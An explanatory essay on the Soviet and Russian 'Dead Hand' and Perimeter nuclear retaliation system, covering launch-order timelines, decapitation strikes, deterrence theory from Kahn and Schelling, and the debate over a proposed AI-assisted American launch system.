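# The Dead Hand: Automatic Nuclear Retaliation and Weapons That Cannot Be Recalled

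## How a nuclear launch order travels, and why a state might automate retaliation

The Dead Hand is the popular name for the arrangement by which Soviet, and now Russian, commanders can order nuclear missiles to launch after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. One part of it is Perimeter, a backup system with its own command posts and command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the launch order in flight. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig objects in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that Perimeter is only one of many channels for the order, while the Dead Hand is the general approach to command that the Soviet Union developed and that Russia, by all indications, still uses.

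The reasons for automating retaliation are easier to understand by first looking at how a launch order normally travels, when the leaders are alive and the communication lines work. The United States has published more about its procedure than Russia has, so outsiders can follow an American order most closely.

### From sensor to silo

The American network of sensors, command posts and radio links was built up piecemeal over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that it contains some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described what those systems and their operators would do from the moment Russia launched its missiles.

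About a minute later, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to several warning centres, including those of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. By minute four the teams there must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles are heading for North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach. Around minute nine or ten the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one. Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, so officers can check the satellite data against a second kind of sensor. The president has until about minute seventeen to decide.

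The president alone makes that decision. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). An aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a case with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans, and the president proves his or her identity with codes from a personal card. The Pentagon's war room then writes the order as a message half the length of a tweet and sends it directly to the crews. The message contains the launch time, the chosen plan and the codes that unlock the missiles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, crews in the Minuteman II silos of the Cold War heard an alarm and then the coded message over loudspeakers, checked that it was genuine, and opened a small red safe. The launch sequence took less than five minutes.

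In Blair's timetable, the silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines start firing some minutes after that, and bombers need eight hours or more to reach their attack positions. The timetable is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits well with a declassified 1975 report by RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND analysts calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision (National Security Archive, 2019).

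The margin is thin even when everything works, and that is for missiles launched from Russian territory, which take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that time and land while the president in Blair's timetable was still deliberating.

Soviet designers added a preliminary command to the chain, which the leadership could issue when the early-warning system reported an attack. It connected the command system so that a later launch order could go through. The preliminary command could not launch missiles by itself, so leaders could issue it early and still wait before deciding whether to launch.

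### Decapitation, and what a state can do about it

Because a launch order passes through so few people and places, an enemy has reason to attack those instead of the missiles. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to destroy a country's leaders and command posts before they can order retaliation. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (2019), the political scientist Daryl Press explains why such a strike is attractive ("NC3" stands for nuclear command, control and communications). He estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, submarines and bombers. The attacker doesn't have to disable the command sites permanently, because slowing warning or communication gives other warheads time to reach the silos.

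Specialists disagree about how well this would have worked in the Cold War. Blair (2014) wrote that either superpower could easily have killed or isolated the other's decision makers, and that neither could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating. Davis (2020), reviewing the open literature, reports that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s expected massive American retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherent. Both could be partly right, since an attacker might kill the president and still face disorganized but devastating retaliation if someone else could give the order.

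A threatened state can try to launch before the incoming warheads land, make sure that enough survives to launch afterwards, or arrange for the order to go out without the leader. In practice, states combine these approaches.

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before any of them has exploded. Its appeal is mainly that missiles in silos, which cannot move, could be fired before they are destroyed. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, published in excerpts by the National Security Archive, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the American silos. Planners wrote the option into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

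Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Critics point out that American sensors and computers produced false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that the president can always wait, and that no one would now read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack.

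In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) favoured keeping the capability, while granting that a compressed decision raises the risk of miscalculation. They also noted that in a large attack the president may fear losing contact with the forces and being unable to respond later, a pressure that faster sensors do not remove. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a guide to the American procedure, gives the plainest version of a common argument against launch on warning, which is that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, where a first strike cannot reach them, so there is no need to rush to launch the silo missiles. This convincingly answers the worry about losing the silos, but not the worry about losing contact with the president, because the crew of a surviving submarine still needs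 an order to fire.

Retaliation after ride-out means launching only after the attack has landed, with whatever forces survive. Podvig says it became the main Soviet plan in the early 1970s. His website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, has two handwritten notes on the subject by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov distinguished riding out the attack from an intermediate option, launch under attack, in which the order goes out after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still on their way. American writers often use "launch under attack" for a launch before any explosion, which causes confusion. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on warning alone and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory.

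Geography pushed Soviet planners toward riding out an attack before retaliating. They had too few minutes between warning and impact, and unlike the Americans, they could not count on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Riding it out gave them time. It also demanded less of the forces than launch under attack, which required missiles that could fly through nuclear explosions. Khromov recalled that hardening the missiles, and above all their electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. Podvig trusts Khromov's account because it contradicts nothing Podvig remembers from the papers of the Soviet official Vitaly Kataev. Podvig says outsiders do not know whether Russia now has a launch-on-warning option.

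Under a ride-out plan, a false alarm does no irreversible harm because nothing launches until bombs have gone off. But if an attack kills everyone authorized to give the launch order, or cuts the links to the launchers, the surviving missiles will not be launched. An enemy who expects this has a reason to attack that way.

A government can close this gap by giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach their superiors (pre-delegation), or by building command posts and transmitters that will still work after the capital is destroyed. The United States also had a command rocket, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) dates to 1961. With such arrangements, the leader no longer has to choose between launching now and perhaps never launching,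 but other risks arise. Press notes that when more people are able to launch, there are more chances of an unauthorised launch. A backup post that acts when it loses contact with the capital also has to judge correctly why contact was lost.

### What happens when the line goes dead

Engineers have long had to decide what a machine should do when its operator can no longer control it. Many trains have a dead man's switch, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver faints and lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. A device that falls into a harmless state when it loses its operator is called fail-safe. The same switch wired to a bomb, so that it explodes when the hand opens, is fail-deadly. Strategic Air Command once had a fail-deadly device for its nuclear bombers. Once the crew had armed it, the weapons would detonate if the aircraft dropped below a set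 height, which would normally mean it had been shot down.

Switches of both sorts respond to an indirect sign of the condition they are meant to detect. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body held the pedal down, so the brakes stayed off and the train crashed. In a system for nuclear retaliation, silence on the line is taken as a sign that the leadership is dead, but broken equipment can also cause silence. This is why Perimeter, by most accounts, requires signs of nuclear explosions as well as silence.

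A fail-safe nuclear force does nothing when it loses contact with its commanders, while a fail-deadly one moves towards launch. Cortino and Murphy describe an American requirement that nuclear weapons must always launch when the president orders it and never launch by accident or without that order. Fail-safe design makes the second part easier to meet but the first somewhat harder, and fail-deadly design does the opposite.

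In automated mode, machines check the conditions and relay the launch order, but a person makes the final decision. In automatic mode, once somebody has activated the system and its conditions hold, the launch proceeds with no further human decision. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian opposition figure, thinks this difference is enormous. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), he argues that a person can hesitate and check the information again.

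Podvig thinks the difference is smaller than it sounds, at least in a reserve command post. An officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than a wire from the light to the key would. Khodorkovsky's case depends on the officer having another source of information and some freedom not to turn the key, and neither is certain after a nuclear attack. Podvig worries more about the beginning of the chain, where computers already process the early-warning data and tired or frightened people may follow them.

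A state can lose control when it issues a launch order or when it activates its command system. Blair told the Congressional Research Service's readers that nobody can reverse a launch order once it has gone out, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the same of an order that follows a false alarm. In Blair's timetable, missiles that leave their silos at minute 22 hit Russia between minutes 50 and 60, and the president cannot recall them during that time. If a command system has been activated but nothing has launched, somebody could in principle still switch it off, provided they learn of the mistake and can reach the system. American procedure has a similar problem, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because the command system stays primed for further strikes after a president's first nuclear order instead of resetting.

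### Evidence on a secret subject

No government has published the working rules of its backup launch system, so outsiders piece them together. They have had some success with American nuclear command, which was almost entirely secret when Paul Bracken published his 1983 book on it. Davis credits the book with a believable account of the most basic issues.

The most direct evidence of Perimeter's design comes from Soviet documents and the recollections of people who worked on it, but these are old and the witnesses sometimes correct one another. Blair first revealed Perimeter to the public, using information from Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected post still made the final decision, and that the automatic part was the relay of the order from the command rockets to the other missiles.

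Purchase records have a different weakness. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian procurement documents. These are strong evidence of the steel and cable at a command bunker in the Urals, but much weaker evidence of what the bunker does in a war, and Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" altogether. Test records have the same limit, since a successful flight proves that a command rocket can transmit but doesn't show who may launch it.

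Official statements deserve more suspicion, since a government that wants to deter an attack benefits from sounding certain to retaliate. Strategic theory explains why a state might want an automatic system but doesn't show that it built one. Engineering analysis is more reliable because flight times and radio ranges can be worked out without trusting anyone's account, although knowledge of the launch procedures still depends on people being truthful.

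Past false alarms show how operators behave under real pressure, but public information about them is uneven and none ended in nuclear war, so they are a poor sample of the cases that matter most. Estimates of the chance of a mistaken launch have to start from those few cases, and they can change greatly depending on how often safeguards are assumed to fail together. War-game experiments can be repeated, but the volunteers know that no real city is at risk.

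## The theoretical case for automatic retaliation, and the case against it

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that a government might have no reason to carry out. Suppose a surprise attack has destroyed a country's cities and killed most of its people. Launching the surviving missiles would kill millions on the other side without bringing anyone back, and it might provoke another attack on the survivors. An enemy who expects the survivors to reason like this may doubt that they would retaliate.

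A machine could remove that doubt. If a government sets its missiles to launch under certain conditions and nobody can interfere, it makes no difference whether revenge still serves a purpose when the time comes. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes this as leaders tying their own hands.

This doubt is easy to exaggerate, though. Survivors might retaliate out of anger or duty, or because their standing orders tell them to, and no attacker could count on them to hold back. The useful question is how likely retaliation has to look to deter an attack.

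### How likely retaliation has to look

Let G be what an attacker expects to gain if nobody retaliates, L what it would lose if the other side did, and p the attacker's own estimate of the probability of retaliation. An attacker who weighs these coolly holds back when

p × L > G

Suppose that, on a common scale, the attacker would gain 10 from the attack and lose 100 if the defender retaliated. To deter the attack, retaliation has to look more than 10 percent likely. The defender can retaliate only if a launch order can reach the missiles and whoever is left to send it decides to do so. If the attacker gives the order a 10 percent chance of getting through and thinks the survivors would send it half the time, p is 5 percent. The expected loss is then 5, which is less than the gain, so the attack looks worthwhile.

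Now the defender builds a buried command post with rockets that can broadcast the launch order, and the chance that the order gets through rises to 95 percent. With the same hesitant survivors, p is about 48 percent and the attacker no longer expects to gain. If a machine replaces the survivors and always launches, p rises to 95 percent.

In this example the better communications are enough to deter the attacker, and the machine only adds to the margin. The machine becomes necessary if the attacker thinks the survivors are very unlikely to act. If it put their chance of acting at one in ten, p would be 9.5 percent, just under the threshold. But if the attacker puts its possible losses at 1,000 instead of 100, a 5 percent chance of retaliation is plenty, and even the badly protected force deters. The case for automation is therefore strongest against an enemy who sees a great deal to gain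 from striking. The most worrying such gain is escaping an attack that the enemy believes is coming anyway.

These sums ignore accidents. Suppose there is also a probability q that the machine launches although nobody has attacked. An adversary who holds back now faces an expected loss of q × L, so the condition for deterrence becomes

(p − q) × L > G

Nobody knows q well, and although a small q hardly affects the adversary's choice, it can matter a great deal to the machine's owner. If an accidental launch would be as destructive as a deliberate attack, the machine is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than q. If that chance is one in a thousand without the machine, even a machine that deterred every attack would not be worth having if it misfired more than once in a thousand years on average.

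### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine later printed the main passages as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined a $10 billion device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be kept out of the enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and a computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set it off.

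Kahn intended the device as a caricature. According to the magazine, most strategists then assumed that any nuclear war would be all-out and unstoppable, and he wanted to show where that assumption led.

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Hudson Institute, the research organisation he later founded, has reproduced this list from the book. The doomsday machine does well on the first four qualities. Kahn even conceded that, leaving aside problems such as coding errors, it would seem the ideal way to deter a direct attack on the United States.

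Kahn rejected the machine because it was "not sufficiently controllable". He argued that deterrence may fail, and that if this machine failed, it would kill too many people and nobody would have a chance to step in. Giving leaders the trigger instead of a computer would not save the idea, he thought, because no Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He expected most decision makers to prefer giving ground to the point of surrender, or living with a large risk of surprise attack. His objection to concentrated power also raises a problem for ordinary arsenals, since the American president has sole authority to launch.

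Kahn also described a less extreme arrangement, the Homicide Pact Machine, under which a failure of deterrence would automatically lead each side to destroy the other. It shares many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks. Its main advantage, he wrote drily, is that people are killed by the other side's weapons instead of their own, a distinction that matters to practical men even if intellectuals miss it. He thought the pact was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Perimeter is closer to the Homicide Pact Machine than to the doomsday machine, since its missiles would hit the enemy. If Yarynich was right that people make the final decision, it is also less extreme than either of Kahn's machines.

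### Commitment and chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why giving up control can be an advantage. He used the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "that's my final offer" achieves little, because the seller knows he could go higher. But if he makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, he can no longer afford to go higher, and the seller must take the offer or lose the sale.

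The bet works only if the seller learns of it and believes it before refusing the offer. A buyer who keeps the bet secret only limits his own freedom to raise his offer. The seller must also not have made a similar bet on a minimum price, since then neither can give way and both lose a sale they wanted. An automatic retaliation system is the same kind of commitment and has the same weaknesses.

In most disputes, a threat of certain mutual destruction is too large to be believable. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". If one person in a rowing boat says to another, "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other may doubt the threat and refuse. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the second has a reason to row. This threat is easier to believe because the first person only has to accept some risk of capsizing, rather than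 choose to capsize.

In its purest form, the threat is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day the wheel spins, with a small, fixed chance of starting a total war. The owner tells the adversary that the box will stop only when the adversary gives in. With a daily chance of 1 percent, the risk of war reaches about 26 percent after thirty days. An adversary who would dismiss a threat of deliberate suicide may still be unwilling to run that risk. An article in War on the Rocks, quoting Schelling, explains that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to prolong the danger by testing the owner's nerve.

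Kahn's doomsday machine is supposed to go off only after an attack, so an accident would be a defect, whereas Schelling's black box pressures the adversary through the possibility of an accidental disaster. The box's owner faces the same danger and needs it to stop reliably as soon as the adversary complies. A backup launch system that a government activated in a crisis would also carry some chance of a mistaken launch. If the adversary didn't know the system was on, both countries would run that risk without either changing its behaviour.

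### Why keep such a machine secret?

That possibility leads to the oldest puzzle about Perimeter, which is why a deterrent would be kept secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone, and the title character points out that this defeats its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) took its title from that complaint when Perimeter became widely known. The NPR presenter Guy Raz said on KPBS (2009) that few people had known until then that such a system existed.

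American officials also seem not to have known about Perimeter. Blair (1993) described how American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles in November 1984 in what looked like an ordinary test, although the Soviet military was exercising the secret system. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson told the former CIA director James Woolsey about it years later, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. By contrast, two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Washington learned of Perimeter and adjusted its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. They cite no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with Woolsey's surprise, though a former CIA director might feign surprise.

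Under the deterrence condition, a secret machine adds no deterrence if the adversary does not suspect that it exists. In the earlier example, the chance of retaliation is 5 percent without the machine and 95 percent with it, and the adversary holds back only if it puts the chance above 10 percent. An adversary that has never heard of the machine estimates 5 percent and attacks. If it thinks there is one chance in twenty that the machine exists, its estimate rises to 9.5 percent and it still attacks. At one chance in ten, the estimate is 14 percent and it holds back. A government therefore does not need to prove that it has a machine, but the other side must take the possibility seriously.

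A state may struggle to convince an adversary that it has such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep the code secret in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. They also point out that a state without a machine has an incentive to claim one, and that leaders are known to dislike giving up personal control. Public declarations help somewhat because a leader caught bluffing loses credibility later. An adversary might also learn the truth from spies or intercepted messages, and might find the claim easier to believe if it came from an autocrat who distrusts his generals.

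Soviet silence could have several explanations. Secrecy would have protected the system's rockets and sensors from attack. Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans already feared retaliation enough, whatever its mechanism. And Soviet officials habitually kept most military matters secret, so the silence may not reflect any theory of deterrence. A Soviet memorandum of 1985 did propose telling the Americans about the system.

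### A system to restrain its owners

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports a different answer from Yarynich and the space historian Alexander Zheleznyakov. They held that Perimeter was never a doomsday machine in the usual sense, because it was meant to influence people on the Soviet side. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists" in Moscow who might want to launch too early in a crisis, since nobody had to rush if the Soviet Union was certain to strike back.

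Yarynich told Thompson that the Soviets had the system "to avoid a tragic mistake." In Thompson's account, if Soviet radar picked up an ominous but unclear signal, the leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down. If it was a real attack, nuclear explosions on Soviet soil would confirm it, and those are much easier to verify than a launch thousands of kilometres away.

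A backup system that can retaliate after an attack could make a leader much less likely to launch on an uncertain warning. Imagine a leader who dreads two mistakes equally, launching on a false alarm and never striking back after a real attack. If waiting meant losing the chance to retaliate in 95 of 100 real attacks, the leader would launch once the warning seemed about 51 percent likely to be true. With a backup system that would retaliate in 95 of 100 real attacks, waiting would carry little risk of losing that chance, and the leader would need to be about 95 percent sure before launching.

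The restraint account also explains the secrecy, because it doesn't require the Americans to know about the system or the decision to retaliate to be automatic. Leaders in Moscow need only trust that somebody in a bunker will receive authority and be able to pass on the order. Kahn and Schelling's kind of threat, by contrast, works best if its owner advertises it and cannot interrupt it. Perimeter as Yarynich described it was secret, switched on only in a crisis, and dependent on human operators, which fits the restraint account better.

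This evidence falls short of proof. Secrecy and human operators would also be natural in a system that cautious generals built simply to retaliate. The account comes from people looking back decades later, and Yarynich, as a former insider, had some reason to present the system favorably. Khromov's recollection also complicates the account. If the Soviet Union never intended to launch on warning alone, Perimeter was not needed to dissuade its leaders from doing so, although it would have made it easier for them to stick to the policy in a panic.

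The strongest objection to the restraint argument is the risk of a false trigger. Turning the system on takes pressure off leaders by leaving sensors and a few people underground to distinguish a nuclear attack from something else. Requiring actual explosions makes this much safer than acting on radar, but leaders are only justified in feeling calmer if they can still switch the system off. Confidence in certain retaliation could also make a leader bolder at the start of a crisis, before there is any warning to wait out.

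### An American dead hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed automatic retaliation for the United States because a president might have too little time to decide on a response and send the order. Ballistic missiles already left little time. They warned that hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and that stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

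They considered three conventional responses:

- building forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example with missiles on trucks or trains
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
- placing American missiles close enough to Russia or China to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope of forcing arms control talks

They acknowledged that each has serious drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth, a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. The system would detect an attack, choose the matching pre-approved response and direct the forces.

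This goes further than Perimeter, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge, because the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. It also gives up Perimeter's best safeguard. Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it, lets leaders wait for explosions, but a system built to respond within a six-minute flight time has to act on warning. A false alarm would produce a real launch unless the president had chosen in advance to wait, in which case the system's speed would serve no purpose.

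The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. Nobody can rehearse nuclear war over and over, the way a program learns the board game Go. They thought such systems were best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a plan. They said their main concern was that somebody address the shrinking decision time, by this means or another.

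Critics mostly ignored the caveats. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Replies from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and in the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* both opened with films about computers that seize nuclear weapons. Another article in War on the Rocks objected that dismissing the debate as a Hollywood fantasy missed what was important, because both countries had long used automation in their warning systems.

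The weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) gave the most detailed reply in *Whither Skynet?*, which argued that the threat had changed little. Over a long distance, he argued, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and gives the president more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is a weapon against coastal targets and could hardly reach a command base in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles had already threatened Washington for decades. He thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

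Not every opponent agreed with him on this. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article that Reader Supported News reposted, accepts that the president's window is shrinking but rejects automatic retaliation as the remedy. O'Brien is persuasive about the glide vehicle, but less so about cruise missiles, because an old danger can still be serious. But a faster computer can't help against a missile that no sensor detects. The only automatic system that could respond to one is the Soviet kind, which reacts after the explosions.

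O'Brien's other objection is that the data would be unreliable or missing. Before a war an adversary would try to feed American sensors misleading information, and once fighting began it would destroy satellites and communication lines. Unlike a Go program, which can see every piece, a machine in a nuclear crisis would have to judge whether a missing signal means an attack, a fault or damage to the network from a conventional battle. O'Brien asked how a machine designed to tolerate such gaps would solve the problem any better than the people it replaced. Computers have become far more capable since 2019, which weakens his doubts about whether they can handle ambiguous evidence, but this doesn't help when an enemy has faked the evidence well or when it no longer arrives.

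He preferred cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and a "letter of last resort", a leader's sealed instructions to a submarine commander in case the government is destroyed. The letter answers the objection that a surviving submarine still needs an order to fire. It is also a commitment that the commander can still disobey.

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, his reply in October 2019, Lowther admitted that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject, and said their argument was more nuanced than the title. In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still cited the original article as the case for an American system, while warning NATO countries against building such a system.

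### If both sides build one

Kahn had imagined one side using an automatic threat to get its way. The computer in his "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would follow world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule in a published American code of conduct. He predicted that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine. Neither government could then concede, like a buyer and a seller who have both made binding bets.

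Schwartz and Horowitz describe a modern equivalent in which Russia invades Estonia and announces that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if its sensors detect NATO forces coming to help. This might be more believable than the same threat from a Russian president, and their survey of British politicians and the public suggests that the automated threat would work slightly better. But if NATO had also automated a promise to intervene, both sides would carry out their commitments and war would follow.

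Machines that only retaliate can coexist, since neither should launch until the other side attacks. But having two roughly doubles the chance of an accidental launch, and an accidental launch by one side is a real attack on the other. If the second machine waits for explosions, the first country has at least the missiles' flight time to explain the error and ask for restraint, though by then the second country may have good reason to refuse. Two systems of the kind Lowther and McGiffin described would allow only minutes between a false alarm in one country and launches by both. Of all these arguments, Yarynich's holds up best when both sides have a machine, because each side gains if the other's leaders feel able to wait.

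Agreements could in principle stop the spread of such systems. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call a valuable first step. Lin (2025) thinks international limits on artificial intelligence in nuclear command are unlikely, because compliance would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that verification might be impossible but still want a binding ban on automated launch, because they think breaking a formal public commitment would have worse consequences for a government than ignoring an informal one.

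## What Soviet documents and officials say about how Perimeter was designed

Soviet officers feared that an American attack would leave them with working missiles and no way to order a launch, though they had given this danger little thought for most of the 1960s. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the General Staff in Moscow would have sent its order to the first silo missiles over the ordinary military communication system. Planners assumed that commanders would have time in a crisis to pass on orders or delegate launch authority. In 1967 the missile forces gained a dedicated command system called Signal, but it still relied on lines and stations that an attacker could destroy, and on crews surviving to carry out the order.

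Much of what outsiders know about this period comes from John Hines, a former US Army officer who interviewed retired Soviet officials in the early 1990s. He used the interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), and in a report for the Pentagon contractor BDM, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). One official, Aleksei Kalashnikov, had headed the scientific committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. He pointed out that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He had calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, while the rocket forces' own research institute estimated 10 percent.

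For a force of 1,400 land-based missiles, about the number the Soviet Union had in 1980, those figures mean 28 launches or 140. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, told Hines and colleagues that planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would do unacceptable damage to the United States. By that standard, 140 launches would be just enough and 28 would be far too few.

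A dispute over missiles had already made the problem more pressing. In July 1969 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gathered some fifty officials near Yalta to choose between two designs. Igor Illarionov, an aide to the party secretary for the arms industry, described the meeting to Hines. The defence minister favoured Vladimir Chelomei's missile, which carried six warheads but was poorly protected. Mikhail Yangel's carried four but was more likely to survive an attack. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that only guaranteed retaliation would deter the United States. Brezhnev avoided the choice by ordering both missiles, but Yangel's supporters won the argument over strategy.

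Illarionov remembered the outcome as a plan to launch before the American warheads landed, but Podvig describes a plan to retaliate after absorbing the attack. Either plan needed a command system that would still work during a nuclear war.

Danilevich recalled that engineers first built safeguards against unauthorised launches, then worked on guaranteeing that the missiles would launch. They duplicated the launch order over telephone and radio channels, then added rockets to transmit it. In August 1974 the Soviet government ordered Yangel's old design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk to develop these command rockets. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), some stood in silos of the SS-17, the missile Yangel had defended at Yalta.

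The command rockets had stronger silos than the missiles they were meant to launch. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the special silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against just over 100 for the ordinary ones. According to a formula in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, a one-megaton warhead has to explode within about 400 metres of a silo built for 100 atmospheres to destroy it. For a silo built for 240 atmospheres, the distance is roughly 300 metres, if blast pressure falls with the cube of distance, as it approximately does so close to an explosion.

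### The launch sequence

That chapter also contains the fullest description of how a launch order could go out after the leaders had died. Together with Podvig's 2025 paper, it gives the following sequence:

1. The leader issues the preliminary command, which connects the command system, after a warning of attack or during a crisis.
2. The leader authorises a command post to retaliate without him if he disappears. He can also activate Perimeter's own command post before anyone has detected an attack.
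3. Detectors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
4. Equipment at the post checks whether it still has contact with the leadership.
5. If the detectors register explosions and contact has gone, the duty crew may send the launch order, using codes that the post itself holds.
6. Command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
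7. The silo missiles that have survived the attack receive the broadcast and launch, even if their crews are dead.

Danilevich had seen that a leader might struggle to order a launch. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that an American strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and asked him to press a button to retaliate. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was definitely an exercise. The sequence lets such a leader start the process and leave the final step to someone else.

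The chapter lists three conditions for a launch without the leader: his prior authorisation, explosions on national territory, and loss of contact with him. Yarynich instead gave Thompson four if-then checks, which Thompson described on KPBS in 2009. If somebody has turned the system on, it checks for evidence of a nuclear explosion. If it finds any, it tries to contact the Defence Ministry. It shuts off if it gets through, and otherwise the power to launch passes to a junior officer in a bunker. Thompson's article in Wired adds that if the line still works, the system waits, probably for between fifteen minutes and an hour, and shuts off if there are no further signs of attack.

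The two lists describe much the same procedure. Turning the system on serves as the leader's authorisation, and both lists include the explosions and the lost contact. Thompson's last step is a result of meeting the conditions, not another condition. It gives the decision to a person, who might still choose not to launch.

The accounts disagree about who must be out of contact before a command post can launch. In the 2001 chapter, it is the leader, as supreme commander. Podvig wrote in 2025 that the system required the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Thompson named the Defence Ministry, and Blair the General Staff. If a bomb killed the leader but the General Staff survived, the chapter's rule would let officers at the central post launch on their own, provided the leader had authorised them. Under Thompson's rule, a bunker elsewhere would still be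 in contact with Moscow and would not launch. Both rules may have existed, one for the central post and one for the reserve posts.

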